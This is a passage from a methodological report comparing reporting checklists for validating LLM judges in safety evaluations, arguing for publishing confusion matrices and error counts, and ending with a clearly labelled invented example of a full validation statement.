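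Baltes and colleagues justify this level of detail with evidence that studies are hard to reproduce. They cite an analysis of 85 software engineering papers about language models. Of the 18 that used OpenAI models and shared their materials, only five were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. Baltes and colleagues also warn that a commercial model can change while its version name stays the same. A report that uses an LLM judge should therefore give the dates of both the validation and the main evaluation, since the model may have changed between them.

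### How the proposals compare

The table shows which disclosures each checklist or method includes:

| | STARD | GRRAS | Rao and Callison-Burch | Norman and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Fiedler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts or confusion matrix | Yes | No | Yes, or precision and recall | No | Needed for the method | No |
| Error rate on each true class | From the counts | No | From the matrix | No | Needed for the method | Yes |
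| How researchers chose the responses | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Ties and abstentions | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Confidence intervals | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement among annotators | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Results for each evaluated model | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes, for comparisons |
| Judge's version and prompt | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
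| Released labels | No | If possible | No | No | No | No |

("Partly" means that the source covers a related point. Lee and colleagues, for example, advise on how to divide labels between the classes, but not on how to draw the sample.)

STARD covers more of these disclosures than any of the four proposals for LLM judges, even though it was designed for medical tests such as blood tests and scans. An evaluator who followed both Rao and Callison-Burch and Fiedler would disclose most of the items on the list. They would mainly leave out the full sampling design, agreement among annotators, the judge's version and prompt, and the labels themselves. The software engineering guidelines cover the version and prompt. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict from their own study, but their protocol doesn't include this as a step.

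### Kappa or the confusion matrix

The proposals disagree most sharply over how to summarise a judge's performance. Norman and colleagues want kappa or alpha as the main statistic, and no step of their protocol produces a confusion matrix. Rao and Callison-Burch also recommend kappa, but want the confusion matrix reported with it because kappa doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient.

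Under the protocol, judges A and B would get the same report if they were equally repeatable, although judge B's failure rate for a well-behaved model is about three times judge A's.

Norman and colleagues have a good case when there is room for only one number and the alternative is the agreement rate. Their judges also chose between two responses, so there was no false-negative rate to report.

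Even for such judges, a three-by-three matrix of human votes against judge verdicts would be useful, because it would show how often each judge called a tie and how often it was right to do so. For MT-Bench, it would also settle whether Norman and colleagues' kappas include ties.

Readers can calculate both kappa and the error rates from a confusion matrix, but they can't recover the matrix from kappa alone, so printing the matrix serves readers who prefer either measure. If the evaluation's result is a failure rate, the judge's false positive and false negative rates are the best headline figures for the validation.

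### Cost, small samples and sensitive data

Rao and Callison-Burch point out that a confusion matrix adds no expense once the labels exist. The main expense is the labels, especially if readers expect separate error rates for every evaluated model. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 6 points takes about 100 labelled failures for each model. Few evaluators could afford this for a benchmark of 16 models, which would need 1,600 labelled failures, and many more labels in total if failures are rare.

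Evaluators could reduce the labeling by taking a modest random sample from each model, publishing the counts for each, and pooling them if the error rates look similar. Small samples can't rule out differences that matter, so pooling would still assume that the models share error rates, but readers could see how much evidence supports that assumption. Fiedler accepts that evaluators need some labels from every model to check whether shared error rates are justified, so sharing them saves less labeling than it otherwise would.

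The objection that error rates based on a few failures are misleading is a reason to print the counts. If a judge catches all three failures in a validation set, readers can see from "3 of 3" that the evidence is thin, but they can't see this from "100% sensitivity". Reporting only kappa, without the counts, would hide the small number of failures without making the evidence any stronger.

Safety evaluators can publish a confusion matrix without revealing how to build a weapon or write a jailbreak. Publishing the judge's prompt is riskier because it may describe what a useful answer to a harmful request contains, and because developers could train a model to satisfy the judge. In their advice on prompts, Baltes and colleagues allow exceptions for privacy, anonymity and confidentiality. An evaluator who withholds a prompt can still name the judge's model and version and give a general definition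 of failure.

### Box-ticking and enforcement

The strongest evidence that checklists can become a formality comes from animal research, where the ARRIVE guidelines play a role similar to STARD's. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, the journal *PLOS ONE* requested a completed ARRIVE checklist for a random half of 1,689 manuscripts. No manuscript in either group complied fully. Full compliance was a demanding target, since reviewers assessed 108 items, but only one item improved even when items were considered individually. This was the description of animal husbandry, which rose from 52.1% to 74.1% of manuscripts.

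Authors may also fill in a checklist inaccurately. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined 250 studies from 2018, of which 18 stated that they followed ARRIVE. None came close to full compliance. Three papers included a completed checklist, but the checklists contained statements that didn't match the papers. However, the same study cites a finding that reporting in ten Nature journals improved relative to comparable journals after a checklist became mandatory.

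People are probably less likely to use a long checklist. STARD-AI, a 2025 extension of STARD for AI-based tests, adds items on topics such as dataset origin, annotation, external evaluation and fairness, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* identifies STARD-AI's length as a possible barrier to use.

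For LLM judges, a short checklist that reviewers check against the paper seems more promising than a long one that authors complete themselves. Reviewers can check a confusion matrix quickly, because its cells must add up to the number of labelled responses and reproduce the reported agreement rate. They can't check a statement that the researchers "validated the judge against human experts" in this way.

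### Who uses these checklists

More than 200 biomedical journals endorse STARD, but endorsement doesn't mean that authors use it. Only 5 of the 74 ultrasound studies in *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* cited the checklist in their methods, although the 74 studies reported about 20 of its 30 items on average.

None of the proposals for LLM judges has comparable support so far, but some researchers already disclose much of the recommended information. Rao and Callison-Burch printed the full matrix in their own study of bibliography entries. FAR.AI's jailbreak leaderboard gives counts, describes its sampling, measures agreement between annotators, and breaks down error rates by domain and by model. The leaderboard shows that thorough reporting is practical even for an evaluation of dangerous requests.

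### A complete validation statement

Suppose a safety report on two chatbots, X and Y, justifies its use of an LLM judge with the sentence "the judge agrees with humans 90% of the time". The statement below could replace that sentence. All of its details are invented.

> The judge is Model J, version 2.1, which labels each response "unsafe" or "safe". We ran it at temperature 0 in March 2026, for both the validation and the main evaluation, with the prompt in Appendix B, which we fixed before choosing the validation set. The test set contains 5,000 responses from each chatbot, one to each test prompt. We chose 500 from each chatbot at random for people to label. Two trained annotators labelled every response independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or the chatbot's name, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed on 930 of the 1,000 responses (kappa 0.78). The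 judge gave no valid verdict on 8 of the 1,000. We count such responses as flagged, both here and in the test set. The judge missed 60 of 200 unsafe responses and flagged 40 of 800 safe ones, so it agreed with the reference label on 900 of 1,000 (kappa 0.68). Youden's J is 0.61 for chatbot X and 0.66 for chatbot Y, a difference of 0.05 (95% interval −0.11 to 0.20). We estimated the corrected failure rates with PPI++, using each chatbot's own labels. Their intervals account for the sampling of test and labelled responses, but not for annotators' mistakes. A public file lists the prompt number, chatbot, verdict and any reference label for every response, without its text.

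The counts and rates would follow in a table, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Invented data | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, flagged | 33 | 107 | 140 |
| Unsafe, missed | 17 | 43 | 60 |
| Safe, flagged | 21 | 19 | 40 |
| Safe, passed | 429 | 331 | 760 |
| False-negative rate | 34% (22% to 48%) | 29% (22% to 36%) | 30% (24% to 37%) |
| False-positive rate | 4.7% (3.1% to 7.0%) | 5.4% (3.5% to 8.3%) | 5.0% (3.7% to 6.7%) |
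| Judged failure rate on the test set | 11.0% | 25.0% | |
| Corrected failure rate | 10.1% (7.9% to 12.3%) | 29.9% (26.8% to 32.9%) | |

The original sentence was true but omitted that the judge misses nearly a third of unsafe responses. These misses make chatbot Y look safer than it is and shrink the measured gap between the chatbots from about 20 points to 14.

An abstract has room for only one sentence about the judge, such as "In a random sample of 1,000 responses, the judge flagged 140 of the 200 unsafe ones and 40 of the 800 safe ones." Readers can calculate the agreement rate, kappa, J and both error rates from these counts.
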